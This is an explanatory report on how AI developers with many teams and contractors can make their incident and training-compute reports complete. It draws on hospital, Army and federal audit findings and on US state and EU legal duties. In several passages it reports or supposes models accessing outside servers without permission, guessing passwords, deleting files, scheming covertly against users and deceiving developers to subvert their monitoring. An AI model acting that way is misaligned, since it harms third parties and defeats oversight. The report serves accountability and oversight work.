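# Complete reporting of AI incidents and computing power in organisations with many units

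## What a complete report is

Companies that develop large AI models report serious incidents involving them and the amount of computing used to make the largest ones. An incident might be a model breaking into a computer system without permission, the theft of the files that make up a model, or an injury to a user. Regulators, the company's own directors and sometimes the public read these reports. Some reports are voluntary, but in some places they are now required by law.

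The people who write such a report rarely have the facts themselves. They collect them from the teams that trained the model, the teams that tested it, the firm that rented out the chips, and the contractor that ran an experiment on its own machines. If one of these sources leaves something out, the finished report looks the same as if there had been nothing to report.

A qualifying event is one that a company must report because it meets the written criteria of a law, a code of practice or the company's own policy. Completeness is the share of all qualifying events that the final report contains or, for computing power, the share of all the computing that counts under the rules. If fifty events qualified and the report contains forty-five, it is 90 per cent complete, regardless of how well it describes them. Accountants use the word in nearly the same sense. ACCA, a professional body for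 accountants, describes completeness as management's claim that the company recorded every business event, reported its balances in full and disclosed every transaction it should have. An AI developer can fail at recording, when an event never enters anybody's records, or at disclosure, when the event is recorded by one team but goes no further.

Nobody knows the denominator of this fraction, and the number of events in a report is only a lower bound on it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, treat counts from public incident databases as a lower bound on harm and warn against reading missing data as an absence of harm. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of posts on X about AI systems that seemed to work covertly against their users' wishes, concluded that the true rate was almost certainly higher than its data suggested,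 and that nobody could determine by how much without the developers' internal monitoring data. So developers hold the best evidence, though it is scattered.

### The parts of a developer

A reporting unit is any team, subsidiary, site, contractor or partner whose events or computing belong in the report. A large developer has many of them, because different people run each stage of making a model. The pre-training team trains a neural network on large amounts of text and other data, using thousands of chips for weeks or months. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly attempts tasks in artificial settings called environments, and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Evaluation teams test what the model can do and how it behaves. Product teams build it into apps and hear from customers when something goes wrong. A security team guards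 the model's files and watches the network. The developer may also have subsidiaries with their own computer systems, cloud suppliers that rent out chips, and outside evaluators, both companies and government institutes, that test the models on their own machines.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one such company, the developer of the Claude models, in some detail. Individual environments there have owners, and other staff review the environments' quality and monitor training. Researchers can temporarily move from pre-training to security work. Oversight was uneven across the company. It had built up monitoring of its internal coding agents, but by its own account this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, and for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on a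 sample of the records afterwards.

No one person sees everything in a company with many units, partly because the units hold different kinds of records. A security engineer can see that a machine sent traffic to an outside address but usually can't see why. The evaluation team may have the model's written reasoning but never look at the traffic. For computing power, the finance department has invoices in dollars, the cluster's operators have a list of jobs, and often only the researchers know which jobs went into which model. A compute ledger would connect these records by listing every job on the company's own or rented chips, with its owner, purpose, chip-hours and model.

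Security adds to the problem. Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold customer data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which is sensible but probably leaves fewer people able to look across the whole company. A list of reporting units also goes out of date each time a team splits or the company signs a new contractor. ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised August 2021)*, an auditing standard from Singapore's institute of accountants, similarly lists large acquisitions and reorganisations among the signs that accounts may contain a misstatement.

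Part of the evidence lies outside the company. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that signs of an incident may sit with partner companies, cloud providers, downstream developers and the applications that use a model's output, and that no single actor can see all of them. Aviation has had this problem for longer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States, which estimated that 91 per cent of them reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff were the only source for 7 per cent of all reports and added information to another 7 per cent, so without them the regulator would have missed some collisions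 and known less about others.

### Runs, transcripts and FLOP

An evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system a task and scores what it does. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program. Software called a harness gives the model instructions and tools, the model reads files, edits them and tries out the result, and a grader checks whether the program now works. One attempt by one model at one task is an evaluation run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial" and explains that testers repeat each task because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. An evaluation with 200 tasks and 50 attempts at each produces 10,000 runs.

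Every run leaves a transcript, the stored record of the instructions, the model's outputs, its tool calls (the commands it gave to other software) and, if the developer keeps it, the model's written reasoning. A transcript is not a record of what happened in the world. In Anthropic's example, an agent writes "Your flight has been booked" at the end of a transcript, but confirming the booking requires checking the airline's database for a reservation. Similarly, the transcript of an incident may show that a model sent a command to a server without showing whose server it was or what damage followed.

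When Anthropic searched its records widely for one type of incident, it covered roughly 481 million transcripts. These included red-team exercises (in which staff attack or provoke a model on purpose), evaluations, reinforcement learning environments and the logs of subagents, which are helper models that a main model assigns tasks to. A person reading one transcript a minute would need about 4,000 working years to read them all.

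Computing has a simpler unit. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, that is, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. (The same letters often stand for operations per second, which is a speed. Here FLOP is always an amount.) A rough total for a training job comes from multiplying four numbers:

$$C = N \times T \times P \times U$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $T$ the running time in seconds, $P$ the peak operations per second of one chip, and $U$ the fraction of that peak that the job really achieved. Ten thousand chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second, running for thirty days at 40 per cent of peak, perform about $10^{25}$ FLOP. Now suppose a second team used 2,000 identical rented chips over the same month to prepare the same model, and nobody asked that team. The true total is about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ and the report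 leaves out a sixth of it. Which of this work a rule counts towards the model is a separate matter; whatever it does count is the training compute.

### Complete, accurate, consistent, on time

A report is complete if it contains every qualifying event, even if some of the details are wrong. For example, suppose a model logs in to a supplier's server without permission during a test. A report that includes this event but names the wrong supplier or the wrong version of the model is inaccurate, but it can still be complete.

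Classification goes wrong in a different way, through inconsistency between entries. If one team files the log-in as a security incident and another files an almost identical one as a fault in the test equipment, the totals by category become meaningless. This need not be carelessness. Sidhu and colleagues note that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently, and they leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. That choice can change the completeness figure. If the same fault appears in forty runs, a unit that counts runs reports forty events and a unit that counts causes reports one, and a central office can't add the two numbers together.

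Whether a report is timely depends on whether one counts from the start of the event, its end or its detection. If a company finds the March log-in in July and reports it the next day, the report is prompt counting from detection but four months late counting from the event. The delay since the event is what matters to the supplier, because its passwords were open to misuse throughout that time.

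These qualities overlap. Auditors use the term cutoff for recording an event in the right period, but Thomson Reuters explains that the body that sets audit standards for American public companies does not list accuracy or cutoff separately, because other headings such as completeness and valuation already cover them. For example, an event that is wrongly left for the next quarter's report is missing from this one. Older guidelines from the CDC, the American public-health agency, list sensitivity, representativeness and timeliness among the attributes for judging a disease surveillance system, and its European counterpart, ECDC (2014), treats the completeness and validity of data separately from sensitivity. Sensitivity, the share of real cases that the system detects, is closer than data completeness to what completeness means in an incident report. Representativeness is also useful, because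 a report with 80 per cent of the events gives a tolerable picture if the missing events resemble the rest, but a bad one if they all happened at one outside evaluator.

A complete report also need not be long. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that reports to regulators be as complete as reasonably possible, but it accepts that not every report needs every category of evidence and that a public summary may have redactions. An entry with too little detail is a smaller fault than a missing entry, because a regulator who reads the entry can ask for more.

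### Two ways to miss an event

A coverage error occurs when a search leaves out a unit, system or set of records. For example, a contractor tests a developer's model in the contractor's own cloud account, and in one run the model deletes a stranger's files. The developer later searches all its evaluation transcripts carefully but finds nothing, because they don't include the contractor's.

In the second example, a reviewer opens the transcript, which is in the developer's own archive. It shows that the model tried a series of passwords on a real company's server. The reviewer mistakes the server for part of the test and closes the file. This is a detection error, because the reviewer searched the record and did not recognise the event in it.

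The difference matters because the remedies have nothing in common. Suppose twenty events qualified, five of them at the contractor and fifteen in the developer's archive, and the search finds twelve of the fifteen. Provided that nothing gets lost afterwards,

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{15}{20} \times \frac{12}{15} = 0.75 \times 0.80 = 0.60$$

The second factor is recall, the share of true cases that a search finds among the records it covers. A perfect search tool would raise recall to 100 per cent but completeness only to 75 per cent, because the other five events are outside those records. Finding them requires a contract, a telephone call or a shared archive. A developer that tests the tool on its own archive will measure 80 per cent and may well mistake this for the report's completeness.

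Compute totals also go wrong in both ways. A rented cluster may be missing from the ledger, or a training job may be labelled "test" there.

Automated monitors do not remove either error. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the cases. Those incidents were faults in running services, so the figure may not apply to a model's misbehaviour in a test. But it suggests that a company that collects only what its monitors flag could miss many incidents that its staff and customers already know about.

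### From the event to the filing

An event happens in a unit, and somebody there notices it or reads an alert from a monitor that flagged it. A person with the written criteria then classifies the event by deciding whether it might qualify. The unit sends a return to a central office, either listing its events or making a nil return, which is a signed statement that the unit looked and had nothing to report. A unit that sends nothing may not have looked, so silence does not count as a nil return. The central office compiles the returns into an incident register, merging entries that describe the same event. The register is the single list in which every suspected event gets an identifier, a date of discovery and a recorded decision. Lawyers, security staff and executives review the result, and the company files it.

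An event reaches the report only if it gets through all of these steps, so losses compound. If each of the six steps after the event (notice, classification, return, compilation, review, filing) loses only 5 per cent of the qualifying events that reach it, about 74 per cent reach the report. If each step loses 10 per cent, about 53 per cent do. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into public incident databases as a similar funnel, and argue that the biases at its stages compound multiplicatively.

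### Who relies on it

Regulators use reports to decide where to look, so when a report omits something, they miss an investigation they would have opened. Omissions also make comparisons unreliable. Mengesha and colleagues stress that a raw count of incidents reflects how readily people report and how widely a system is used, as well as how often it does harm. A developer that searches thoroughly will therefore report more incidents than a careless rival and may look more dangerous, which discourages searching. Wei and Heim add that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine deters people from volunteering what they know.

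People and firms harmed by an incident may first hear of it from the developer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two affected organisations the company had reached had not detected the activity themselves. If the developer leaves such a firm out of its report, the firm will go on using passwords that somebody else has read.

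When a developer doesn't disclose an incident, other developers lose a warning. Anthropic began that review of its own records after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed an incident, and would presumably have started later, or not at all, without that disclosure. Independent researchers are in an even weaker position. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that when developers keep incident records to themselves, outsiders can neither analyse the records nor hold the developers to account.

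The company's board uses the report most directly and is perhaps the least likely to notice a gap in it. Directors decide whether to resume a suspended test, pay for better monitoring or keep a contractor, and they see only what those below them have reported. If the contractor's five events are missing, the board may renew the contract because the contractor's record looks clean.

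## How qualifying events drop out on the way to the final report

A report doesn't show what was left out of it, so auditors who study omissions compile their own list of events that happened and trace each one through the organisation's records to see how far it got. The clearest examples come from hospitals, the US Army and government departments. Their work is unlike an AI developer's, but reports pass through these organisations in much the same way.

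### Events that nobody notices or recognises

HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, took a nationally representative sample of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. Reviewers read their medical records and found 299 events in which care had harmed a patient. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether each event had appeared in their incident reporting systems or any other surveillance system, and they answered for 266.

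Hospitals missed half of patient harm events, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the hospitals missed 49 per cent of the events and that HHS OIG could not tell whether they had captured another 16 per cent. That leaves 94 events, or 35 per cent, that they certainly captured, so the share they missed could be anywhere from 49 to 65 per cent. In a 2012 study, the share missed was 86 per cent.

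Some events go unreported because nobody notices them. Suppose a model reaches a third party's server during an overnight evaluation, no monitor flags it, and in the morning the researcher looks only at the score. Nobody opens an entry in the incident system, but the transcript and network logs will contain a record of the event, and the third party's server logs may too. HHS OIG similarly found its events in charts that staff had written for other purposes. Finding such an event requires that somebody has kept the logs and searches them deliberately, and even a deliberate search can miss events, as Anthropic's did in 2026.

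More often, hospital staff saw what had happened and didn't think it counted. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* breaks down the hospitals' explanations. In 46 per cent of the missed events, staff saw a known complication or side effect as part of normal care, not as harm. In another 20 per cent, they could not distinguish the event from the patient's underlying disease. Capturing that type of event was not standard practice in 16 per cent of cases (Fierce Healthcare has 18 per cent), and in 8 per cent the hospital agreed that its system should have worked. Better software would probably have helped with the 8 per cent and perhaps with the 20. About 62 per cent, the "not harm" and "not standard practice" cases, were missed because of what the hospital had decided to count. HHS OIG found that these definitions varied widely, so one hospital would report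 an event that another would not.

An AI developer can easily fall into the same habit. An evaluation team that has watched models guess passwords in hundreds of runs may come to see this as normal model behaviour, and stop filing it even when the password belongs to a real company. The team may also mistake misbehaviour by the model for a fault in the test equipment, the equivalent of the underlying disease, because the two can look very alike. An unrecognised event is easier to trace than an unnoticed one, since somebody has usually described it in run notes or a bug ticket. If that person also wrote down why it didn't qualify, a second reader can check the reasoning in a minute or two. Otherwise the second reader first has to find the description among thousands of tickets that nobody marked as possible incidents.

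### Events that stay in the unit

HHS OIG also checked whether hospitals had reported the 94 captured events to outside bodies. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires hospitals to report certain infections to a national tracking system, and many states require reports of serious harm. Clinicians compared each event with these rules. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), 15 of the 94 events had to be reported, and hospitals had reported five. They had reported four of the nine events required for the national system and one of the eight required by states (two events had to go to both). The seven events not reported to states included two that contributed to a patient's death and two that caused permanent harm.

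The numbers are small, and HHS OIG counted "don't know" answers as not reported. Still, the hospitals had already detected these events and had them in their own systems. Some staff had misread the criteria. Others couldn't tell whether anyone had sent a report, including for one of the two deaths.

If hospitals captured reportable events at the same rate as other events, roughly 12 per cent of reportable events ($0.35 \times 0.33$) reached the authorities. That assumption may be wrong, but an earlier HHS OIG sample of 293 harm events supports a similar figure more directly. State rules required 35 of those events to be reported, and hospitals had reported only three of the 293, so at most 9 per cent of the required reports arrived.

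At an AI developer, an event that stays in its unit leaves a local ticket or chat thread with no matching entry in the central incident register. The warnings at OpenAI that staff did not escalate in 2026 are an example. A team that has changed an exposed password or fixed a test environment may feel that it has dealt with the matter. Hospitals gave a similar reason for not investigating events, saying that they already knew the cause and had put it right. But a repair usually also leaves a trace, in the form of a dated change to the code or access settings, and somebody can later ask what prompted it.

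### Losses between systems, in copying and between periods

The US Army records domestic abuse involving soldiers in two systems, one for the programme that supports families and one for its police. For criminal incidents the two should match. In July 2023 Army auditors compared them at ten of the Army's roughly 60 installations, for the fiscal years 2019 to 2021. POGO's *Thousands of Army Domestic Abuse Incidents Uncounted, Audit Shows*, by a watchdog group that obtained the audit through a freedom-of-information request, reports that 1,962 incidents were missing from one system and 2,294 from the other. Of the incidents in the family programme's system, 70 per cent had no counterpart in the police system, and 56 per cent of the police entries had none in the family programme's. (The counts and the percentages don't fit together as a single overlap, so they cannot give a total number of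 incidents.)

The Army told POGO that it needs both systems because the two organisations have different requirements. A developer's security team and evaluation team could reasonably say the same of their own tools. The security tool might file events by machine and time, while the evaluation tool files them by model and task. A central office that collects from only one tool misses anything recorded only in the other.

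An event lost in this way is among the easiest for an auditor to find, because it is already recorded in one system and a comparison will show that the other has no matching record. But if the two systems share no identifier, the same log-in may appear under the machine's name in one and the model's name in the other, and the auditor will count two omissions where there are none.

Data often move between systems through a person with a spreadsheet. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and its follow-up, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), both reports from the US Congress's audit office, show how much depends on such people. The Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency, writes annual reports to Congress from data that other agencies send it. Its officials told GAO that the data often have gaps or errors, that staff spend a lot of time getting the agencies to correct them,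 and that staff draft the reports manually.

Removing duplicates is the riskiest part of this work. Suppose three teams each report that a model logged in to an outside server on 12 May. Two of them saw the same log-in, while the third saw a different model on a different server. There were two events, so a compiler who keeps only one report drops an event, while keeping all three counts one log-in twice. In its 2023 report, GAO found duplicate entries in the lists of four agencies.

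A copying error leaves a discrepancy in the counts. If 212 entries reached the central office but the draft has only 209, and the compiler's notes show that two were merged into others, one entry is unaccounted for. A gap in a numbered sequence also shows that an entry is missing. But if the compiler typed over the only copy of the spreadsheet and kept no notes, the only evidence left is the units' own copies of what they sent.

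An event can also drop out without anybody making a mistake, when a team and the central office use different dates to assign it to a reporting period. Suppose a model misuses a password on 28 June and the team discovers it on 3 July. The team files by date of discovery, so it puts the event in its third-quarter return. The central office sorts by date of occurrence, so it removes the event as belonging to the second quarter, whose report has already gone out. The event then appears in neither report. To find such events, somebody has to look in the register for entries with dates in two different quarters and check them against both reports.

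Hospitals have similar boundaries. TechTarget reports that 4 per cent of the missed events happened after the patient had gone home. In another case, staff did not report a *C. difficile* bacterial infection because they believed the patient had it before admission, which would have exempted them from reporting it. HHS OIG's physicians determined that the infection had developed more than three days after admission.

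### Units that nobody asked

A unit that is never asked to report will not send a return, and the central office has no reason to notice. GAO found this problem in 2021, when it asked federal agencies about facial recognition. Twenty agencies that employ law enforcement officers owned or used such systems, some of which belonged to state or local bodies or to private companies. Most agencies did not track which outside systems their staff used, so a list of the systems an agency owned would have left these out. GAO recommended that 13 agencies start tracking them, and 10 had done so by November 2023.

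A contractor's cloud account creates the same gap at an AI developer, because the developer's incident records contain no trace of it. Evidence that the unit exists can be found in contracts, invoices, payroll and the list of accounts with access to the model. Comparing the people the company pays with those it asked to report finds units that no search of transcripts could.

Even a complete list can be badly out of date within a year. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 571 uses of AI reported by 11 federal agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. A complete list from 2023 would have covered about half of the uses in 2024, even if the agencies had retired none.

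Those figures come from inventories that an executive order requires most agencies to keep. For the 2023 report, GAO compared the inventories of 23 civilian agencies with the government's own instructions. Twenty agencies had reported a total of 1,241 uses of AI. Only five gave comprehensive information for every use, and the other 15 had gaps or errors. Thirteen left out required details such as the stage of development or the office responsible, and nine entered stages that weren't among the permitted answers. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, entered "FDA approved" for one use because, its officials said, none of the choices fitted and there was no option for "other". GAO was mostly checking entries that the agencies had submitted, so the figure of five in 20 reflects the quality of those entries, not how many uses were missing from the inventories.

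Of the three agencies that reported nothing, one was exempt from the requirement, and the other two, including SBA, said they had no uses of AI. GAO returned to SBA in May 2026, and Hansen's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* summarises the result. SBA had published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, partly because officials believed that nothing qualified, although at least one qualifying system was in use. Staff compiled an internal list in 2024 but never published it. SBA published an inventory, with seven uses, in March 2026.

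GAO found that SBA had no procedures to ensure that it met the requirement, so its answer of "none" was closer to a missing report than to a nil return. GAO recommended that SBA define who was responsible. The other agencies' follow-up was also slow. The Department of Homeland Security sent GAO its next inventory in response to the criticism, but GAO found that gaps remained.

Sometimes only outside evidence reveals that reports are missing. American states that receive certain federal grants must report deaths in prisons, jails and police custody to the Department of Justice. GAO's *Deaths in Custody* (2022) compared the records that states submitted for fiscal year 2021 with publicly available data and identified nearly 1,000 deaths that states potentially should have reported but had not. Of the submitted records, 70 per cent lacked at least one required element, such as the person's age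 or the circumstances of the death.

The public sources are incomplete, so the number of missing deaths could be higher than nearly 1,000. Some of those deaths may also fall outside the law, which is presumably why GAO wrote "potentially". The department issued guidelines in December 2023 for judging whether states comply, and it now requires a plan from each state that applies for the grants. GAO closed its recommendation on that basis. These changes are evidence of better procedures, but only repeating the comparison would show whether the missing deaths are now being reported.

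### How the losses multiply

When some steps lose more than others, it matters which one a company improves. Suppose that staff or monitors notice 70 per cent of qualifying events, that people recognise 80 per cent of those as qualifying, that units pass on 90 per cent of what they recognise, and that 95 per cent of what arrives survives compilation. Then

$$0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.4788$$

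and the report contains 48 per cent of the events. Of every 100, 30 go unnoticed, 14 go unrecognised, between five and six stay in the units, and two or three disappear in the central office. If that office made its own work perfect, the total would rise only to 50 per cent, whereas raising the first rate from 70 to 85 per cent would bring it to 58.

This multiplication does not assume that the steps are independent, provided that each rate is a share of the events that reached that step. In practice, a developer is more likely to measure the rates in separate tests. It might plant fake incidents to see how many the monitors notice, then give reviewers a set of sample transcripts to see how many they recognise. Multiplying those two results assumes that an event's chance of being recognised is unrelated to its chance of being noticed, which is doubtful, because a spectacular event is easier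 both to notice and to recognise.

Suppose that half of the events are obvious and half are subtle. People notice 95 per cent of the obvious events and recognise 95 per cent of those they notice. For the subtle events, the rates are 45 and 65 per cent. The average rates are still 70 and 80 per cent. Multiplying these averages gives 56 per cent, but about 60 per cent of events get through both steps. Subtle events are under-represented, making up only about a quarter of those that get through.

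A second calculation concerns the number of units. If 40 units send returns, and each return is complete with probability 0.98, the probability that all of them are complete is

$$0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$$

So more than half of all reports will have a gap, even though every unit is very reliable. For a 95 per cent chance of no gap, each unit would need a probability of about 0.9987 of reporting completely. The 45 per cent figure does not measure how much is missing, since an incomplete unit may have left out only one event in fifty.

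Here it does matter whether units fail independently, so that an incomplete return from one makes an incomplete return from another neither more nor less likely. The errors in GAO's inventories do not look independent. Nine of the 20 agencies mistakenly listed research projects that the instructions excluded, and 13 left out required details. Units that share a form or a definition tend to fail together. The probability of a complete report ranges from 20 per cent if no two of the 40 units ever fail in the same period ($1 - 40 \times 0.02$) to 98 per cent if all 40 always fail together.

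The true figure for a developer could be well above 45 per cent, but a shared misreading would still remove the same type of event from all 40 returns. For example, every unit might think that attempts on real servers don't count if the model failed to get in. The returns would then agree with one another, and the central office would see nothing odd.

### Five per cent of public incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analysed 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms. The study started with 1,365 records, kept those from 2020–2026, and removed scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and other cases with little bearing on how organisations supervise their systems. Internal monitoring had detected 24 of the 480 incidents (5 per cent). The other 456 came to light through journalists, users,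 researchers, regulators and lawsuits.

It would be easy to conclude that companies detect one in twenty of their own incidents. But an incident enters a public database only if it becomes public, and a problem that a company finds and fixes by itself often doesn't. Let $s$ be the true share of incidents that companies detect internally, $p_{\text{in}}$ the chance that such an incident becomes public, and $p_{\text{out}}$ the chance for an incident that an outsider detects. The share in the database is then

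$$\frac{s \, p_{\text{in}}}{s \, p_{\text{in}} + (1-s) \, p_{\text{out}}}$$

If companies and outsiders each detect half of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of those detected by companies become public against 95 per cent of those detected by outsiders, the database will show companies detecting 5 per cent. It would show the same figure if companies really detected only 5 per cent and all incidents were equally likely to become public, so the database alone can't establish the true share. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that it probably underrepresents incidents that companies resolve internally, and that this may inflate the share detected by outsiders. Incidents that nobody noticed are in neither group.

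The study's most striking comparison needs even more caution. It coded 87.5 per cent of the internally detected incidents as at least partly meeting the EU AI Act's rule on monitoring, against 5.3 per cent of the rest. The study warns that companies with good monitoring may simply be better run. A more basic problem is that it coded compliance automatically, and for this rule the coding used the method of detection together with keywords about monitoring. An incident that internal monitoring had detected was therefore likely to count as compliant almost by definition.

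A developer could make better use of the database as a checklist. The 456 externally detected incidents are events that somebody outside the company knew about, like the deaths that GAO found in public sources. A regulator could select the incidents that involve one developer and qualify under the rules, then look for each in that developer's reports. This would not give an overall rate of completeness, but each missing incident would need an explanation.

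### Mistakes and motives

Most of the losses described so far can happen without bad intentions. But reporting an incident often harms the person who reports it. Jacquelyn Campbell, an expert on domestic violence, described to POGO the position of a soldier's wife who knows that after a report her husband could lose his promotion or his career, and her family its income. A contractor who hopes for another contract from an AI developer faces a milder version of the same problem, as does a researcher whose experiment would stop during an investigation. The developer itself may fear a fine or bad publicity.

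An omission looks the same in the final report whether it came from confusion or concealment, but the pattern of errors can help tell them apart. Honest confusion should produce mistakes in both directions, and the federal AI inventories contain many of each. Agencies left out entries that belonged, but they also listed 277 research projects that didn't, and the State Department later removed 15 entries because they weren't AI. An agency trying to hide its use of AI would be unlikely to add extra entries, so these errors are fairly good evidence of confusion, at least among the agencies that submitted an inventory.

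Severity also gives evidence of why events were missing from hospital systems. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm. This counts against deliberate concealment, because fear of the consequences should keep the worst events out most often. But it also suggests a weakness in the systems, since a well-run system should catch severe events more often.

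The evidence is less clear for reports to outside bodies, where a hospital has more to lose. Hospitals voluntarily reported seven of the 79 captured events, which suggests some willingness to report. However, the mistaken belief about the *C. difficile* infection favoured the hospital, because it implied that there was no duty to report. One such case does not establish a pattern, but if nearly all of an organisation's misreadings went in its favour, confusion would be a poor explanation. HHS OIG had already raised concerns in 2017 that some hospitals were departing from the federal definitions.

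Gaps in the count of deaths in custody are even harder to interpret, because they depended on how the federal government collected the data as well as on how states reported it. According to *Prison and Jail Officials Failed to Report Thousands of Deaths in Custody*, by the legal non-profit Equal Justice Initiative, the Department of Justice's statistics bureau had gathered the data successfully for nearly 20 years. In October 2019 the government gave the job to an office that distributes grants and barred it from checking the states' figures against public sources. States may have taken advantage of this, or they may have made mistakes that nobody corrected. Counting the missing deaths in each state before and after the change would help to separate these explanations, especially if the count showed whether deaths that embarrassed officials were left out more often than deaths from illness.

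The strongest evidence of deliberate omission would be a document from the time showing that somebody knew an event qualified and chose to leave it out. Weaker organisations tend to lack records of why an event was left out, whether or not the omission was deliberate. SBA officials could not fully explain why their 2024 list went unpublished. They pointed to staff turnover and a lack of documentation, an explanation that is probably true but that nobody can now check.

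On balance, honest failure is enough to explain most of what HHS OIG found in hospitals and GAO found in the inventories. A wish to save work or keep the numbers low may still have shaped the rules that staff followed in good faith. A narrow definition of harm does both, and once it is written into a procedure, staff can leave events out without hiding anything. The same could happen at an AI developer whose evaluation team writes its own definition of an incident.

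## Deciding which events and which units must be covered

A developer needs one written scope for the whole company before it collects reports from its units, so that they don't each define an incident differently. The scope states which events count as incidents and which units must report them. It starts from what the law requires, because a company may report more than that but not less.

Few AI developers seem to have published a framework for reporting serious incidents. A survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no information on such a framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The survey's latest entries date from October 2025. OpenAI now has a disclosure policy.

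### The legal duties in December 2026

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is already in force. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Somebody accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
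2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

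A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

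New York and Illinois have adopted the same four categories in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrites the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* differ from California's law mainly in their deadlines.

The European Union's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the EU market. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the Act defines a serious incident by what an AI system directly or indirectly causes: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

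The deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter came out of working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign it must still report under the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's power to enforce them a year later.

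| Regime | Who files | What qualifies | Deadline, and when the clock starts | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | The four categories | 15 days from discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | The same four | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
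| Illinois (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | The same four | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm, from learning of the model's involvement | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

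All three states add a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a developer learns that someone could soon die or be badly hurt because of the incident, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, but the law doesn't define that word. A developer could argue that it discovers an incident only when it concludes that the event meets the definition, even if one of its researchers saw the event weeks earlier. Illinois leaves little room for this argument, because its deadline runs from when the developer learns the facts. New York's law lists both starting points, and a cautious company would count from whichever came first. If a team leader reads a damning transcript at 9 a.m. on Monday, the report to New York or Illinois is probably due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, even if the central office hears nothing until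 Wednesday. Neither law specifies whose knowledge counts as the developer's, but a company that counts only its lawyers' knowledge is taking a risk.

The reports also differ. The states require little more than the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies and a short, plain description. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but doesn't have to. Under the Code, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the developer must describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. It must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, file a final report within 60 days after that, and keep the documents for at least five years. A developer that doesn't have all the facts at first should file anyway and record that some are missing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU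 AI Act*.

It is easy to copy a definition from the wrong law. California's *Labor Code section 1107*, the part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers, has its own definition of "critical safety incident", which covers foundation models below the frontier threshold and includes a theft of weights that damages only property. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk AI systems under Article 73, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The duty for general-purpose models is in Article 55.

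### A break-in that may not qualify

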